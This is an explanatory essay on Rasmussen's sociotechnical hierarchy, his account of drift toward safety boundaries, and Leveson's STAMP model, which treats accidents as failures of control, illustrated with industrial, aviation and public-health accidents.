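# Rasmussen's Sociotechnical Hierarchy and Leveson's STAMP: Safety as a Control Problem

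## Why chains of events were not enough, and what systems theory offered

Rasmussen's sociotechnical hierarchy and Leveson's STAMP are related accounts of why accidents happen in sociotechnical systems, which are combinations of people, organisations, rules and machines that together run a process. Jens Rasmussen, a Danish researcher who worked for many years on the safety of nuclear power plants, set out his account in 1997. Nancy Leveson, an engineer at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, introduced STAMP (Systems-Theoretic Accident Model and Processes) in the article *A New Accident Model for Engineering Safer Systems* (2004) and expanded it in the book *Engineering a Safer World* (2011). Both treat safety as a control problem. People and machines at many levels share the work of keeping a potentially harmful process within limits, and an accident means that their control was inadequate.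 Most safety engineering had instead treated an accident as a sequence of failures or errors.

A small accident at a chemical plant in England shows how the chain-of-events and systems views of accidents differ. Trevor Kletz, a safety adviser at the chemical company ICI, described it in a company newsletter, *Black Boxes and Accident Investigations* (1981), and again in a symposium paper, *Some Human Problems With Computer Control* (1982). A computer ran a batch reactor, controlling the flow of catalyst into the reactor and of cooling water to its condenser. Its programmers had set it to leave all controlled variables as they were and sound an alarm if anything went wrong in the plant. One day, the computer had just added catalyst and begun to increase the cooling water flow when it received a signal that a gearbox was low on oil. It sounded the alarm and held the controls where they were,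 so the water flow stayed low. The reactor overheated, the relief valve lifted, and the contents escaped into the atmosphere.

Leveson reads this as an accident in which no component failed. In her view, every part, including the software, did what its specification required, so more reliable parts would not have helped. Together the parts produced a hazard, which is a system state that leads to a loss under worst-case surrounding conditions. A loss is any harm or damage that the people concerned find unacceptable. Leveson calls this a system accident, a term she takes from the sociologist Charles Perrow, who defines it differently.

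The claim that "no component failed" is a little too strong. According to Kletz's newsletter, the signal that the gearbox was short of oil was false, so something in the measuring equipment had evidently malfunctioned. The operators went to investigate, and by the time they discovered the error, the reactor had overheated. The interpretation still holds in substance, because a true signal at the same moment would also have held the cooling water flow where it was. A better oil gauge would have prevented that day's discharge but left the dangerous rule in place.

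The plant had even undergone a HAZOP (Hazard and Operability study), an older method in which a team looks for deviations from intended operating conditions. The team did not understand the computer's inner workings and regarded it as a "black box" that would do what they wanted without their needing to know how. Kletz wanted such teams to establish exactly what the computer would do for each deviation, such as more flow, less flow or a loss of power, and to give up blanket instructions of the form "when a fault develops, do this". He wanted to apply the existing method with more curiosity, whereas Leveson came to think that the theory beneath the existing methods was flawed.

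### Accidents as chains of events

An event-chain model explains an accident as a sequence of failures or errors, each leading to the next. The chain can branch, and engineers can build it in either direction. In failure modes and effects analysis, they list the ways a component can fail and trace each failure forward. In a fault tree, they start from the loss and work backward, asking at each step what would have been enough to cause the event. They use an "or" gate when any one of several events would be enough, and an "and" gate when several must occur together.

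If an accident needs two independent events, each with a probability of 1 in 100, the probability of both is 1 in 10,000. The usual remedies are therefore to remove an event or to add another condition that must hold at the same time, such as the failure of a backup component. Leveson illustrates this with a pressurised tank: moisture corrodes the metal, the weakened tank bursts, and fragments fly into the plant. The designer can coat the steel, thicken it, fit a diaphragm that bursts first, lower the operating pressure as the tank ages, or put up a mesh screen to contain the fragments. Each measure breaks the chain at a different point, and she agrees that this approach works well for purely physical failures.

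Even in the tank example, the chain omits earlier decisions that made the accident more likely. Managers who are short of money may drop the plan to lower the tank's pressure, or change the plant so that people have to work near the tank. Such decisions can also affect several parts of a system at once, and multiplying the probabilities of events is valid only if the events are independent. A builder who saves money on the foundation of an oil platform may well save money on the structure above it too, so the two tend to fail together. Redundancy can also create problems. When NASA flight-tested an experimental aircraft with two versions of its computer control system, every software problem came from the part that managed the redundancy. Leveson writes that the control software, which was much simpler, "worked perfectly".

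Software fits the scheme badly for another reason. Many fault trees contain a box labelled "Software Fails", which Leveson considers useless and misleading. A program is a design and does not wear out, and in most software-related accidents the program did what its engineers intended. An engineer drawing a fault tree for the reactor could enter the false oil signal as a failure, but would have no failure to enter for the computer, even though its behaviour turned a minor fault into a discharge.

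### Where the chain stops, and what joins it

An investigator can always add an earlier event to a chain, so the "root cause" is just where the investigation stopped. Leveson lists the usual reasons for stopping: the event is of a familiar type, it departs from a standard, it is the first one anybody feels able to correct, the information runs out, or the answer is politically acceptable. Rasmussen had argued that investigators so often stop at an operator because it is hard to continue backtracking "through" a human being.

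The choice of which event to treat as the cause can affect whether an accident happens again. In June 1972 a cargo door opened in flight on an American Airlines DC-10 over Windsor, Ontario, and part of the passenger floor gave way, damaging the control cables. The pilot, who had trained himself to fly the aircraft on its engines alone, landed safely. Accident investigators and engineers at the subcontractor that had designed the fuselage recommended changes to the aircraft. The manufacturer, McDonnell Douglas, attributed the incident to the baggage handler who had closed the door, and made only a change intended to stop handlers from forcing it shut. In March 1974 the cargo door of a Turkish Airlines DC-10 opened near Paris, the floor collapsed, and 346 people died.

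Leveson's second objection concerns the links. In 1995 an American Airlines Boeing 757 crashed near Cali, in Colombia. Two events before the crash are beyond dispute: the pilot asked for clearance to fly the approach named Rozo, and later typed the letter R into the flight management system, the computer that was supplying navigation information. He should have typed ROZO. The letter R stood for another radio beacon, Romeo, near Bogotá, and the aircraft turned toward the mountains. At least seven explanations join the one event to the other:

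- The captain, in a rush to descend, entered the waypoint without the normal check by the other pilot.
- The pilot changed course without verifying the effect on the flight path.
- The approach chart identified Rozo as R, while the computer used a different identifier.
- The computer gave no indication that the first beacon on its list was not the nearest one with that identifier.
- The airline had neither warned its crews about duplicate identifiers nor trained them adequately in the computer's logic.
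- The supplier of the charts and the navigation database, Jeppesen-Sanderson, had not told airlines that the two differed.
- No single worldwide standard governed the providers of such databases.

Each explanation is plausible and logically sufficient to account for the sequence. Each also points to a different remedy, from disciplining a crew to writing an international standard, so the investigator's choice of explanation largely determines what will change.

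The seven do not compete, and a defender of event chains could reply that a careful analyst would record them all. Kletz's newsletter supports that reply. In the same issue he compares accident investigation to peeling an onion, using the example of a small fire that began when a spark from work on some seized bolts reached a drain. The outer layer of recommendations concerns better drain covers. The next concerns whether a lubricant would have kept the bolts from seizing and whether access had to be so poor. The innermost concerns management, since the works rules required flameproof sheets but everyone habitually used cheaper polythene. Kletz needed no new theory of accidents to get that far. Leveson grants that some investigations do this well, including the report on the space shuttle Challenger, but thinks their quality depended on who was investigating. She objects that the chain itself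 gives an analyst no guidance on where else to look.

William Johnson had tried to supply such guidance in the 1970s by adding management to fault trees, in a method called the Management Oversight Risk Tree (MORT). It became a checklist of hundreds of questions, such as whether supervisors had adequate technical support. Leveson finds the list useful for auditing but thinks its generality limits its value.

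Leveson still sees a use for event chains. They work best when one or several components fail in a fairly simple system, and the physical events just before a loss are the part of an investigation least open to dispute. But event chains are poor at representing circular influences, or influences that act on many events at once, such as a company's attitude to safety.

### What systems theory offered

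Splitting an accident into events is an example of analytic reduction, a general scientific method. A researcher divides a system into parts and its behaviour into separate events, studies each alone and then combines the results. This works if the parts behave the same alone as they do in the whole, are not linked by feedback loops, and combine in a simple way, as in structural mechanics. If a system has very many interchangeable parts, as a gas does, researchers can use averages instead. Leveson draws on Gerald Weinberg, a writer on general systems thinking, for a third category called organised complexity. The parts of these systems interact too much to be studied separately, and the systems have too much structure for averages to work. She includes living things, societies, complex software and many modern engineered systems in this category.

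W. Ross Ashby, a British psychiatrist, had made a similar argument about the sciences at large. In *An Introduction to Cybernetics*, Ashby (1956) wrote that researchers had followed the rule of varying one factor at a time for a century because they had mostly chosen systems that allowed it. In a highly connected system, changing one factor immediately changes others, perhaps a great many. Ashby proposed cybernetics, the study of control and communication in animals and machines, as a way to deal with such systems.

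Cybernetics is part of what Leveson calls systems theory, which she dates to the 1930s and 1940s. She credits Norbert Wiener with applying the approach to control and communications engineering, and Ludwig von Bertalanffy with developing similar ideas in biology and suggesting that they could form one general theory. She also takes from Bertalanffy the distinction between closed systems, whose unchanging components settle into equilibrium, and open systems, which can be pushed out of equilibrium by exchanges with their surroundings. A chemical plant is an open system. It stays in a steady state only while something keeps correcting it, and whatever corrects it needs information about what is happening.

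Leveson draws most on Peter Checkland, a British systems theorist, who based systems theory on two pairs of ideas: emergence and hierarchy, and communication and control. An emergent property belongs to a whole, arises from how its parts interact, and cannot be found in any one part. Checkland's example is the shape of an apple, which has no meaning in a description of single cells. A hierarchy, in his sense, is a series of levels, each of which has its own emergent properties and limits the freedom of the level below. "Control is always associated with the imposition of constraints," he wrote, and Leveson builds her theory on that idea. A safety constraint is a limit on behaviour that keeps the system out of hazardous states. In the reactor, the constraint concerned the relation between two valves: the catalyst valve should not be open unless enough cooling water was flowing.

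Leveson uses a valve to distinguish safety from reliability. Reliability is the probability that a component meets its specification over time under given conditions. An engineer can measure a valve's reliability on a test bench, but not its safety, which depends on the plant around it. The two properties can even conflict. Strengthening a tank makes it burst less often, but when it does burst, the pressure is higher and the damage may be worse. Operators who depart from written procedures are unreliable by definition, yet some have prevented accidents by doing so. Leveson concludes that high reliability is neither necessary nor sufficient for safety. The logic is hard to fault, but it doesn't establish how often safety and reliability diverge in practice, and she argues that point mainly from individual cases.

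Enforcing a constraint takes a feedback loop. A controller (a person, an organisation or a program) receives feedback about the process from sensors, compares it with the limits it has to maintain, and applies control actions through actuators such as valves and motors. Disturbances keep pushing the process away, and the loop keeps bringing it back. From Ashby's book Leveson takes four conditions for control:

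- The controller has a goal, such as a temperature to maintain.
- It has a means of action, so that it can change the state of the process.
- It has, or is, a model of the process.
- It has a way to observe the state of the process.

The reactor's computer had sensors and valves, but once the alarm sounded it had the wrong goal. Its rule was to hold the controls still rather than keep the temperature down. The program also didn't account for fresh catalyst needing more cooling.

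Ashby describes successful control as a kind of blocking. Disturbances act on a few essential variables only through the regulator, and a good regulator keeps those variables within set limits whatever the disturbances are. For example, a thermostat might keep a water bath between 36 and 37°C despite draughts and cold objects. With a good autopilot, passengers cannot tell whether it is gusty outside.

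The proof that a controller needs a model came later. Engineers had regarded model-making as optional until Conant and Ashby (1970) argued in *Every Good Regulator of a System Must Be a Model* that it was compulsory. They used S for the states of the regulated system, R for the regulator's actions and Z for the outcomes that the two jointly determine. They measured success by the entropy of the outcomes, H(Z) = −Σ p(z) log p(z), which is zero when the outcome never varies and grows as outcomes scatter. If a regulator responds to the same state sometimes with an action that leads to outcome A and sometimes with one that leads to outcome B, shifting probability from the rarer outcome to the more common one would lower the entropy, so this regulator cannot be the best. In the best regulator, all the actions used in a given state lead to the same outcome, and the designer can discard all but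 one of them. The simplest of the best regulators therefore assigns exactly one action to each state, and it is a model of the system in the sense that it is a mapping from S to R.

The theorem is narrower than its title. The "model" amounts to a table of responses and need not allow a controller to predict anything. Entropy also measures only how constant the outcome is, not whether it is good, so a regulator that produced the same disaster every time would count as perfect. Leveson's requirement is stronger, because a controller must know the current state of the process and be able to estimate what each control action will do to it. She supports this requirement with accidents in which a controller was wrong about the state.

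Little of this mathematics entered Leveson's own theory. Her book's chapter on systems theory contains no equations. She lists the delays in a control loop's actuator, process and sensors, and notes that they limit how quickly a controller can correct a disturbance. A control engineer with equations for the process could calculate how much delay the loop will tolerate. An appendix introduces system dynamics, Jay Forrester's method for simulating feedback in organisations, but Leveson mainly borrows a set of concepts and a diagram of the loop. These suit her purpose because nobody has equations for a ministry that inspects waterworks, and the same few terms can describe both the ministry and a valve. They give an analyst questions to ask about a system but no figure for its risk. Rasmussen had already extended the idea of a control loop from reactors to companies and governments, and Leveson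 presents her model as building on the upper levels of his.

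## Rasmussen's hierarchy and the drift toward the boundary of safe work

Rasmussen (1997), in *Risk management in a dynamic society*, describes how his research moved up from machinery to legislation. He and his colleagues at Risø National Laboratory in Denmark began by designing control and safety systems for hazardous plants. They soon learned from accident records that there were problems between operators and machines, so they took up psychology. Because other people planned the operators' work, the group turned to management research. It then turned to law, because managers' commitment to safety depended partly on regulation. The combined findings of these disciplines helped in designing tools for individual workers and managers, but they didn't explain how the whole system performed. People often adapted to a local safety improvement in unpredicted ways that cancelled its benefit.

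### Six levels of control

Rasmussen therefore drew the whole sociotechnical system as one control structure with six levels. The lowest level is the hazardous work itself. Each higher level acts on the level below it and depends on feedback from that level.

| Level | Passes down | Receives as feedback |
|---|---|---|
| Government | Laws | Safety reviews, accident analyses and public opinion |
| Regulators and associations | Regulations | Incident reports |
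| Company | Company policy | Operations reviews |
| Management | Plans | Logs and work reports |
| Staff | Actions | Observations and data |

At the top, legislators weigh safety against other goals, such as employment and the balance of trade. Regulators, industry associations and unions turn the law into rules for particular kinds of workplace, and each company fits those rules to its own equipment. At every step, people add details that those above them did not know. The main outside pressures that disturb the structure differ by level. They are changes in politics and public awareness at the top, markets and finance at the company level, changing skills and education among managers and staff, and new technology in the work itself.

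Instructions from above are never complete, because their writers cannot foresee every local condition and often write for one task at a time, while workers handle several at once. Rasmussen concludes that people practically never follow rules to the letter, and notes that civil servants can strike by "working-according-to-rules". After an accident, an investigator can therefore easily find someone who broke a formal rule by following established practice.

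Academic disciplines tend to divide this hierarchy into horizontal layers. Sociologists and management researchers compare organisations across many industries, with little attention to the physical process at the bottom, which engineers study. Rasmussen wanted vertical studies, which follow the control of one type of hazard from the legislature to the machinery. His shipping example, based on tanker and car ferry accidents, shows what a study of a single layer could miss. Shipowners influenced the classification societies, which set and check technical standards for ships, and the two groups cooperated without keeping legislators adequately informed. In the depressed shipping market of the 1980s, competition also neutralised insurers and national administrations. Companies were influencing the levels of the hierarchy that were supposed to control them.

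The levels also change at different speeds, with technology moving fastest, management structures more slowly, and law slowest. Regulators in the United States typically needed six to ten years to develop adequate detailed rules, by which time the equipment might have changed. One response was the "general duty clause", which obliges employers to keep workplaces free of recognised hazards that are likely to cause death or serious harm, but lets them choose how. Rasmussen saw this as a move toward feedback control, since people who know the workplace now work out the details. This change also makes the upper levels more dependent on good information. "No control system will perform better than its measuring channel," he writes. Rasmussen and Svedung (2000), in *Proactive Risk Management in a Dynamic Society*, state explicitly that somebody must measure the actual level of safety and compare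 it with a stated target.

### How work moves toward the boundary

Rasmussen explains why control weakens over time by picturing the possible ways of doing a job as points in a space with three boundaries. A company that crosses the first fails economically. Crossing the second gives people more work than they will accept. Crossing the third makes performance functionally unacceptable and may lead to an accident.

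Inside these boundaries, people have some freedom in how and when they do things, and they vary their methods as local conditions change from day to day. Rasmussen compares this variation to the Brownian motion of molecules in a gas. On its own, it would have no consistent direction, but workers notice which variations save effort, and managers encourage those that save money. A crew that skips a check on a busy day and comes to no harm has found a cheaper and easier way to work, and has a reason to keep it. The effort gradient pushes activity away from the workload boundary and the cost gradient pushes it away from economic failure, so together they push it toward the third boundary.

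Safety campaigns create a gradient that opposes the pressures of cost and effort. They can keep a margin between the limit that people perceive and the point at which control is lost. Those pressures are permanent, however, so a campaign works only for as long as it continues.

Cook and Rasmussen (2005), in *Going solid*, developed the model further for hospitals. They distinguish the real accident boundary from a "marginal boundary", the limit an organisation treats as acceptable. A widely publicised accident usually moves the marginal boundary inward in one step. During a long quiet period it can creep outward, because each harmless crossing makes the next seem normal. Staff feel overwork and managers see financial losses, but only an accident shows unambiguously where the accident boundary lies.

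Cook and Rasmussen also consider how suddenly an organisation can move. In one large American hospital, a surgical patient could not go to the recovery room because it was full. A patient there was waiting for an intensive care bed. The patient in that bed was well enough for an ordinary ward, but the ward bed was still occupied by a man waiting for a relative to take him home. The hospital remained in this state for about five weeks. When there are no spare beds to absorb a delay, a minor event in one unit can cause a large change in another, and an organisation already near its margin may cross it.

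### Why defences decay unnoticed

Designers of hazardous plants usually provide several layers of defence, so that the failure of one does not cause an accident. This also hides damage, because if somebody disables one layer, the others still work and nothing visible happens. Whether that person's action is safe depends on what other people, possibly in another department or company, have done to the remaining layers. Rasmussen expects such defences to degenerate systematically wherever pressure to save money dominates. Eventually an ordinary variation in somebody's behaviour triggers the accident. Preventing that act would probably only have postponed the accident until something else triggered it.

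His main illustration is the ferry *Herald of Free Enterprise*, which capsized outside the Belgian port of Zeebrugge in March 1987 after sailing with its bow doors open. The accident killed 193 people. Rasmussen's causal tree includes decisions from six areas: vessel design, harbour design, cargo, passengers, traffic scheduling and the operation of the ship. A shipyard had added weight by installing extra equipment, truck companies routinely carried excess loads, and the ferry took excess passengers, all of which affected its stability. The company had also transferred the ship to Zeebrugge, where the berth differed from the one at Calais, and the docking procedure changed. The tree also includes time pressure, standing orders, the crew's working patterns and unsafe rules of thumb.

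An analyst can draw this tree easily after the accident. Beforehand, each decision-maker was trying to be cost-effective in one area and could not see how the decisions would combine. The example is weaker evidence for drift, because the tree has no dates and so doesn't show practice moving steadily toward a boundary. It also doesn't distinguish a reasonable scheduling decision from carrying too many passengers, which is harder to defend even from a local point of view.

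### Mapping decisions and making boundaries visible

Rasmussen and Inge Svedung, a Swedish risk researcher, developed the AcciMap to show where in the hierarchy such decisions were made. Their example is a truck that ran off the road and spilled oil into a drinking-water reservoir. The lowest level of the map describes the equipment and surroundings, including a difficult roadside and snowfall. The level above traces the events. The truck was going too fast, another truck blocked the road, the driver lost control, and the tank ruptured. The higher levels show the haulage company's schedules, the local authority's road maintenance and budget, the regulations for cargo tanks, and national transport policy. People made most of these decisions for reasons unrelated to the accident, but the side effects contributed to it.

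After using the map to identify the relevant controllers, the analyst asks whether each had clear objectives, accurate information about the state of the system, the competence to act on it, and enough commitment to give safety the necessary resources. The first three questions resemble the conditions for control that Leveson later took from Ashby. The last concerns motives, so it does not apply to simple control devices such as thermostats.

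The AcciMap still includes event chains. *Advancing a sociotechnical systems approach to workplace safety* credits Rasmussen with the first fundamental engineering model to combine social and technical explanations of accidents, but classes it as an event-chain model with social influences added. The truck example fits that description, since a sequence of physical events runs across the lower part of the map.

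The usual way to prevent accidents is to widen the margin between normal work and loss of control. Rasmussen doubts that the extra margin will last, because people adapt to it. He cites studies of anti-lock brakes and separate bicycle paths in which changes in behaviour offset the intended gain. The psychologist Gerald Wilde had explained such findings as "risk homeostasis", a tendency to keep perceived risk constant. Rasmussen thinks people respond to how the car or machine handles near its limits rather than to risk in the abstract. This matters to designers because, if a new device makes the loss of control more abrupt, people may continue to work just as close to the limit, with less chance of recovering from a mistake.

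Rasmussen considers it more promising to identify the boundaries of safe operation, make them visible to the people doing the work, and let them practise coping near them. This might also improve efficiency, because working close to a known boundary may be safer than relying on a large margin that erodes unpredictably. The proposal depends on finding the boundary. Rasmussen thinks analysts can do this for tightly structured systems such as power plants, but calls it a research problem for less structured work.

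### Three classes of hazard

How well anyone can locate a boundary depends on the hazard, so Rasmussen distinguishes three classes of hazard, each with its own strategy. He places them on a log-log graph of accident frequency against the size of the loss, with a line sloping down at 45 degrees. If f is the accepted frequency and L the loss, then log f = c − log L along this line, where c is a constant, so f × L is also constant. This means society accepts an accident with ten times the loss only if it happens a tenth as often.

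Frequent, small accidents, such as injuries on building sites, have many different sources. These accidents happen often enough for safety managers to count injuries, look for patterns and see whether the rate is falling. Rasmussen calls this the empirical strategy.

Aircraft crashes, train collisions and hotel fires are rarer, and their hazards are better defined. Safety in these areas has improved through an evolutionary strategy, in which investigators study the latest major accident and engineers add or improve defences against that kind of event.

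Society cannot wait to learn from accidents such as a nuclear meltdown or a runaway reaction at a chemical plant. These hazards need an analytical strategy, and Rasmussen considers probabilistic risk analysis an important part of it. Analysts estimate how often each defence will fail and calculate the chance that all of them will fail together. The result is valid only while the plant stays as the analysts assumed. Rasmussen thinks most of the recent major accidents in large industrial systems happened when organisations under competitive pressure operated outside those assumptions.

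He proposes stating the assumptions explicitly and using them as specifications for running the plant. Once the plant is operating, managers can update the analysis with data on how people actually run and maintain it, so they no longer need to predict human performance. This makes the analysis useful for feedback control, but checking each defence separately would not be enough, because one budget cut could weaken several at once.

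### Evidence for the drift

Rasmussen drew his 1997 evidence from past disasters, citing court reports on Bhopal, Flixborough, Zeebrugge and Chernobyl as showing "a systematic migration of organisational behaviour toward accident". This evidence leaves out organisations that came under the same pressure but stopped in time or never drifted, so it cannot show how often pressure produces drift or how often drift ends in an accident. The boundary diagram does not give these frequencies either, because its axes have no variables or units.

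Researchers tested Rasmussen's framework more systematically on a disease outbreak in Walkerton, Ontario, a Canadian town of 4,800 people. In May 2000, *E. coli* bacteria entered the town's water system. At least seven people died and 2,300 became ill. The public inquiry, led by the judge Dennis O'Connor, found causes at several levels, which *Factors that led to the Walkerton tragedy* lists as physical causes, the utility's operators, its commissioners, the Ministry of the Environment and the provincial government. The researchers used the inquiry's 700-page report to assess how well the framework explained the outbreak.

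They found that the framework's predictions closely matched the contributing causes. Physical conditions, unsafe working practices, weak oversight by local government and the provincial regulator, and provincial budget cuts had interacted. Some of the forces behind the outbreak had been at work for 20 years, and the people involved had received little feedback about their effect on safety. *Sociotechnical systems, risk management, and public health* (Woo and Vicente, 2003) compared Walkerton with an April 2001 outbreak of the parasite *Cryptosporidium* in North Battleford, Saskatchewan, and found that all levels of the system had contributed to both.

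These cases show that the framework can organise the findings of a large investigation that Rasmussen had no part in, but they are a fairly weak test of the causal claim. If investigators look hard enough, they will find a contributing cause at every level in most public disasters, and budget cuts are also common in places where the water stays clean. A stronger test would be to compare Walkerton with similar towns that had no outbreak, or to predict which utilities were becoming unsafe.

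In 2021, researchers turned Rasmussen's verbal account into a system dynamics simulation. In various scenarios, the simulated organisation drifted toward its safety margin much as he had described. This shows that his assumptions are enough to produce the drift, which a diagram alone cannot do. The simulation does not establish whether real organisations have the same feedback loops at the same strengths.

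Measuring drift in a real system requires a variable for each part of the diagram. In *Toward Operationalizing Rasmussen in Evolving Software Systems*, Krasnovsky (2026) defines such variables for software that retries failed requests. A retry can make a failed request succeed, but it also adds work, so engineers may limit the share of attempts that are retries. If that share is r and the limit is ρ, the margin is m = ρ − r. The margin then changes by Δm = Δρ − Δr, which separates a change in the limit from a change in the software's behaviour.

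In two of Krasnovsky's eight recorded runs, the software reached the same state: 100 first attempts and 20 retries, or a retry share of 16.7%. The limit was 50%, so both runs had the same margin. The share had just fallen to that level in one run and risen to it in the other, a difference that could not be seen from a single reading. Krasnovsky then lowered the limit to 20% for the second run without changing the measurements, and the calculated distance to the limit fell from 1.394 to 0.193 on a scale based on ratios between types of request.

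In a separate experiment, Krasnovsky tracked gradual shifts in how 11 software components shared processor time, comparing a detector that used ratios between the shares with one that used the raw shares. Both detected all 250 shifts, but the ratio-based detector was earlier in 207 cases. Across all 250, it was earlier by an average of about 50 seconds.

Krasnovsky can therefore measure the direction of movement and the distance to a declared limit, neither of which Rasmussen's diagram defines. However, the limits were administrative, and Krasnovsky has not yet connected them to actual service failures. The faults in the retry runs were scripted, and the measurements don't cover the organisational pressures that, in Rasmussen's theory, cause the drift.

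## STAMP: accidents as inadequate control

Rasmussen explained why work drifts toward the boundary of safety, and STAMP is mainly about the controls that should keep it inside that boundary. In Leveson's account, accidents happen when safety constraints on a system's development, design or operation are missing, or when the responsible controllers do not enforce them. Component failures, outside disturbances and unsafe interactions between parts that are working correctly lead to a loss only if the controls do not handle them adequately.

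In STAMP, a component failure is one possible cause of an accident, and the analyst still has to explain why it happened. The space shuttle Challenger broke up in 1986 after a rubber O-ring failed to seal a gap in a booster rocket's joint and hot gas escaped. Leveson treats the O-ring as a control on the release of gas. She asks why engineers chose a design that did not provide that control, why they missed the flaw during development, and why managers did not respond properly to feedback from operations. Earlier flights had returned with eroded O-rings, and engineers had raised concerns about cold weather.

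The theory is hard to refute when stated this broadly. Leveson writes in her book that any accident must involve at least one of a short list of control problems, so no accident could count against STAMP. In her 2004 article, she proposes the more modest hypothesis that systems theory is a useful way to analyse accidents. Researchers can test this hypothesis by checking whether analysts who use STAMP find causes and remedies that others miss.

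### Constraints, process models and the control structure

STAMP has three parts: safety constraints, control loops with process models, and the safety control structure. Engineers begin with a constraint on the whole system and derive narrower ones as they design it. In Kletz's chemical reactor, the temperature had to stay below a certain level. Once the designers chose to cool the reactor with a condenser, water had to flow whenever catalyst was entering. Once they gave a computer control of the valves, the program had to open the water valve before the catalyst valve. That last requirement is specific enough for a programmer to act on, unlike an instruction that the software must not fail.

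A constraint can be enforced passively or actively. For example, a high-power outlet is passively protected if its circuit runs through the door that covers it, because opening the door cuts the power. An active version needs a sensor to detect the open door and a controller to switch off the power, so it can go wrong in more ways. Designers often have good reasons to prefer active controls, such as lower weight or the ability to work over long distances. Computers have made these controls common. They have also removed many physical limits on how complicated a design can be, which Leveson calls "the curse of flexibility".

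Every controller also needs a process model, as Ashby's conditions for control require. The model contains the current state of the process, the relationships that should hold among its variables, and the ways the process can change. A thermostat's model needs only one or two variables, while a model for air traffic control needs many. A person who supervises an automated controller needs a model of the automation as well as of the process. Managers also need models. The manager of an oil refinery, for example, has to know the condition of its safety equipment and how well its workers are trained, while the head of the oil company needs a broader, less detailed picture of all its refineries.

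Feedback keeps these models up to date, but designers have to decide in advance what feedback a controller will need. In several major accidents, including the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant, an indicator showed the electrical signal sent to a valve rather than the valve's actual position, so the operators misunderstood the state of the plant.

The safety control structure connects the control loops from top to bottom. For the water system behind the Walkerton outbreak, Leveson defines the hazard as public exposure to *E. coli* or other contaminants in drinking water. The safety constraints are that water quality must not be compromised and that, if it is, public health measures must reduce the risk of exposure. Canada's federal government is responsible for a nationwide public health system. The province sets up regulators, gives them resources and checks their work.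 Local utilities add chlorine, measure how much remains, and act on signs of contamination. Chlorine readings provide quick feedback, while laboratory samples are more accurate but take longer.

Control in this sense does not require detailed orders, as the general duty clause shows. Leveson also does not think government regulation is always necessary. In aviation, she gives manufacturers the main responsibility for safe design, with the regulator overseeing their work.

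### How control fails

The 2004 classification of control flaws lists what can go wrong at each point in the control loop. It applies to both a valve controller and a government ministry.

| Flaw | Forms it can take |
|---|---|
| Inadequate control actions | Nobody identified the hazard; the control procedure does not enforce the constraint; the process model is wrong; controllers do not coordinate |
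| Inadequate execution | A command does not get through; an actuator works badly; the action comes too late |
| Inadequate feedback | The design does not provide it; the communication channel is flawed; the information arrives late; a sensor works badly |

A control procedure can become inadequate when the conditions it was designed for change. Designers of early pacemakers assumed that patients would be adults who lay quietly in a doctor's office while the device was programmed. Doctors later began using pacemakers in children, so engineers had to revisit the safety analysis. The Ariane 5 rocket had a different trajectory from Ariane 4, but its developers kept the same software in the inertial reference system, which supplied navigation data. The rocket was lost on its first flight.

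Leveson thinks that system accidents most often result from a mismatch between a controller's model of the process and the process itself. The model may be wrong from the start, or become wrong because feedback is missing, inaccurate or badly processed. In the crash near Cali, the cockpit displays omitted waypoints behind the aircraft, which helped keep the crew from realising they had already passed the one they were looking for.

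In *Moving Beyond Normal Accidents and High Reliability Organizations* (2009), Leveson, Dulac and colleagues used NASA's Mars Polar Lander to show how an accident can happen without a component failure. The spacecraft's legs unfolded during its descent in December 1999, producing spurious signals in the touchdown sensors. This noise was normal and expected, but the software engineers had been told that such signals meant the spacecraft had landed. The program therefore registered a landing and shut down the descent engines too early, and the lander crashed. It was not transmitting during the descent, so investigators had to infer this sequence.

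The software had to control the descent speed until touchdown, and it violated this constraint because its process model contained a false value. The legs, software and engines all met their specifications, but the designers had not accounted for the interaction between the legs and the engine-control software. Leveson also traces the loss to a higher level of control. The accident report criticised a poorly handled change from management by "oversight" to management by "insight". Under "insight", managers set objectives and leave more of the detail to the levels below.

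Poor coordination is another source of inadequate control actions. Jacques Leplat, a French psychologist who studied industrial work, argued that accidents are most likely where two controllers' areas meet or overlap. At one iron and steel plant, a signal that showed transport workers the state of the blast furnace stayed broken because the furnace and transport departments each waited for the other to fix it. In Leplat's study of the steel industry, 67% of technical incidents with material damage occurred where groups worked together, though these places were a small share of all work areas. The figure fits his argument, but these places may also have differed from others in other ways, such as being busier or more dangerous.

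Investigators can use the classification to decide where to look, but it does not rank what they find. One accident can also fit several categories. The Mars Polar Lander loss, for example, involved ambiguous feedback and a wrong process model, and poor communication during development led to both.

### What Leveson changed in Rasmussen's model

Leveson keeps Rasmussen's hierarchy and his account of drift. However, Rasmussen and Svedung apply control ideas mainly to the social and organisational levels, and still describe the events of an accident as a chain. Leveson extends the control loops down to the technology, so the same terms describe a legislature, a pilot and an autopilot.

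Rasmussen and Svedung concentrate on operations and treat engineering design as an input. Leveson draws two hierarchies side by side, one for development and one for operation, each with legislators at the top. An aircraft manufacturer may control only the development side. It has to tell airlines what it assumed about maintenance and operating conditions in its safety analysis, and the airlines have to report how the aircraft performs in service. A regulator may be divided in the same way. At the US Federal Aviation Administration, one group certifies aircraft types and another supervises airline operations.

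Rasmussen and Leveson also emphasise different parts of an accident. Rasmussen worked mostly on the process industries, where analysts commonly study what follows once a hazard has been released. Leveson puts more weight on keeping the system out of the hazardous state. All these additions make her model harder to draw. She concedes that STAMP does not lend itself to a simple picture of how accidents happen, but she thinks the simple pictures mislead.

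### Perrow's normal accidents

Charles Perrow, who coined the term "system accident", was more pessimistic than Leveson about what control can achieve. He developed normal accident theory after studying Three Mile Island, where more than half of the reactor core melted. His encyclopedia entry *Accidents, Normal* attributes the accident to four failures. Three had happened before, and the fourth was in a newly installed safety device. Operators could easily have handled any one of them alone, but together the failures produced misleading indications, and the operators made matters worse by following their training.

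Perrow starts from the fact that nothing people design, build or run is perfect. Small failures will happen, so designers add alarms, buffers and backups. In a system with high interactive complexity, two or more failures can occasionally combine in a way that no designer anticipated and that operators cannot understand in time. If the system is also tightly coupled, its processes run quickly and in a fixed order, with little slack, so the trouble spreads before anyone can stop it. Perrow concludes that such a system will eventually have an accident like this, however hard people try to prevent it. He calls these accidents "normal" because they are inherent in the system, even if they are rare.

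He placed different industries and organisations on a chart with these two properties as its axes:

| | Linear interactions | Complex interactions |
|---|---|---|
| **Tight coupling** | Dams, rail transport | Nuclear plants, chemical plants, aircraft, space missions |
| **Loose coupling** | Most manufacturing, trade schools | Universities, research and development firms |

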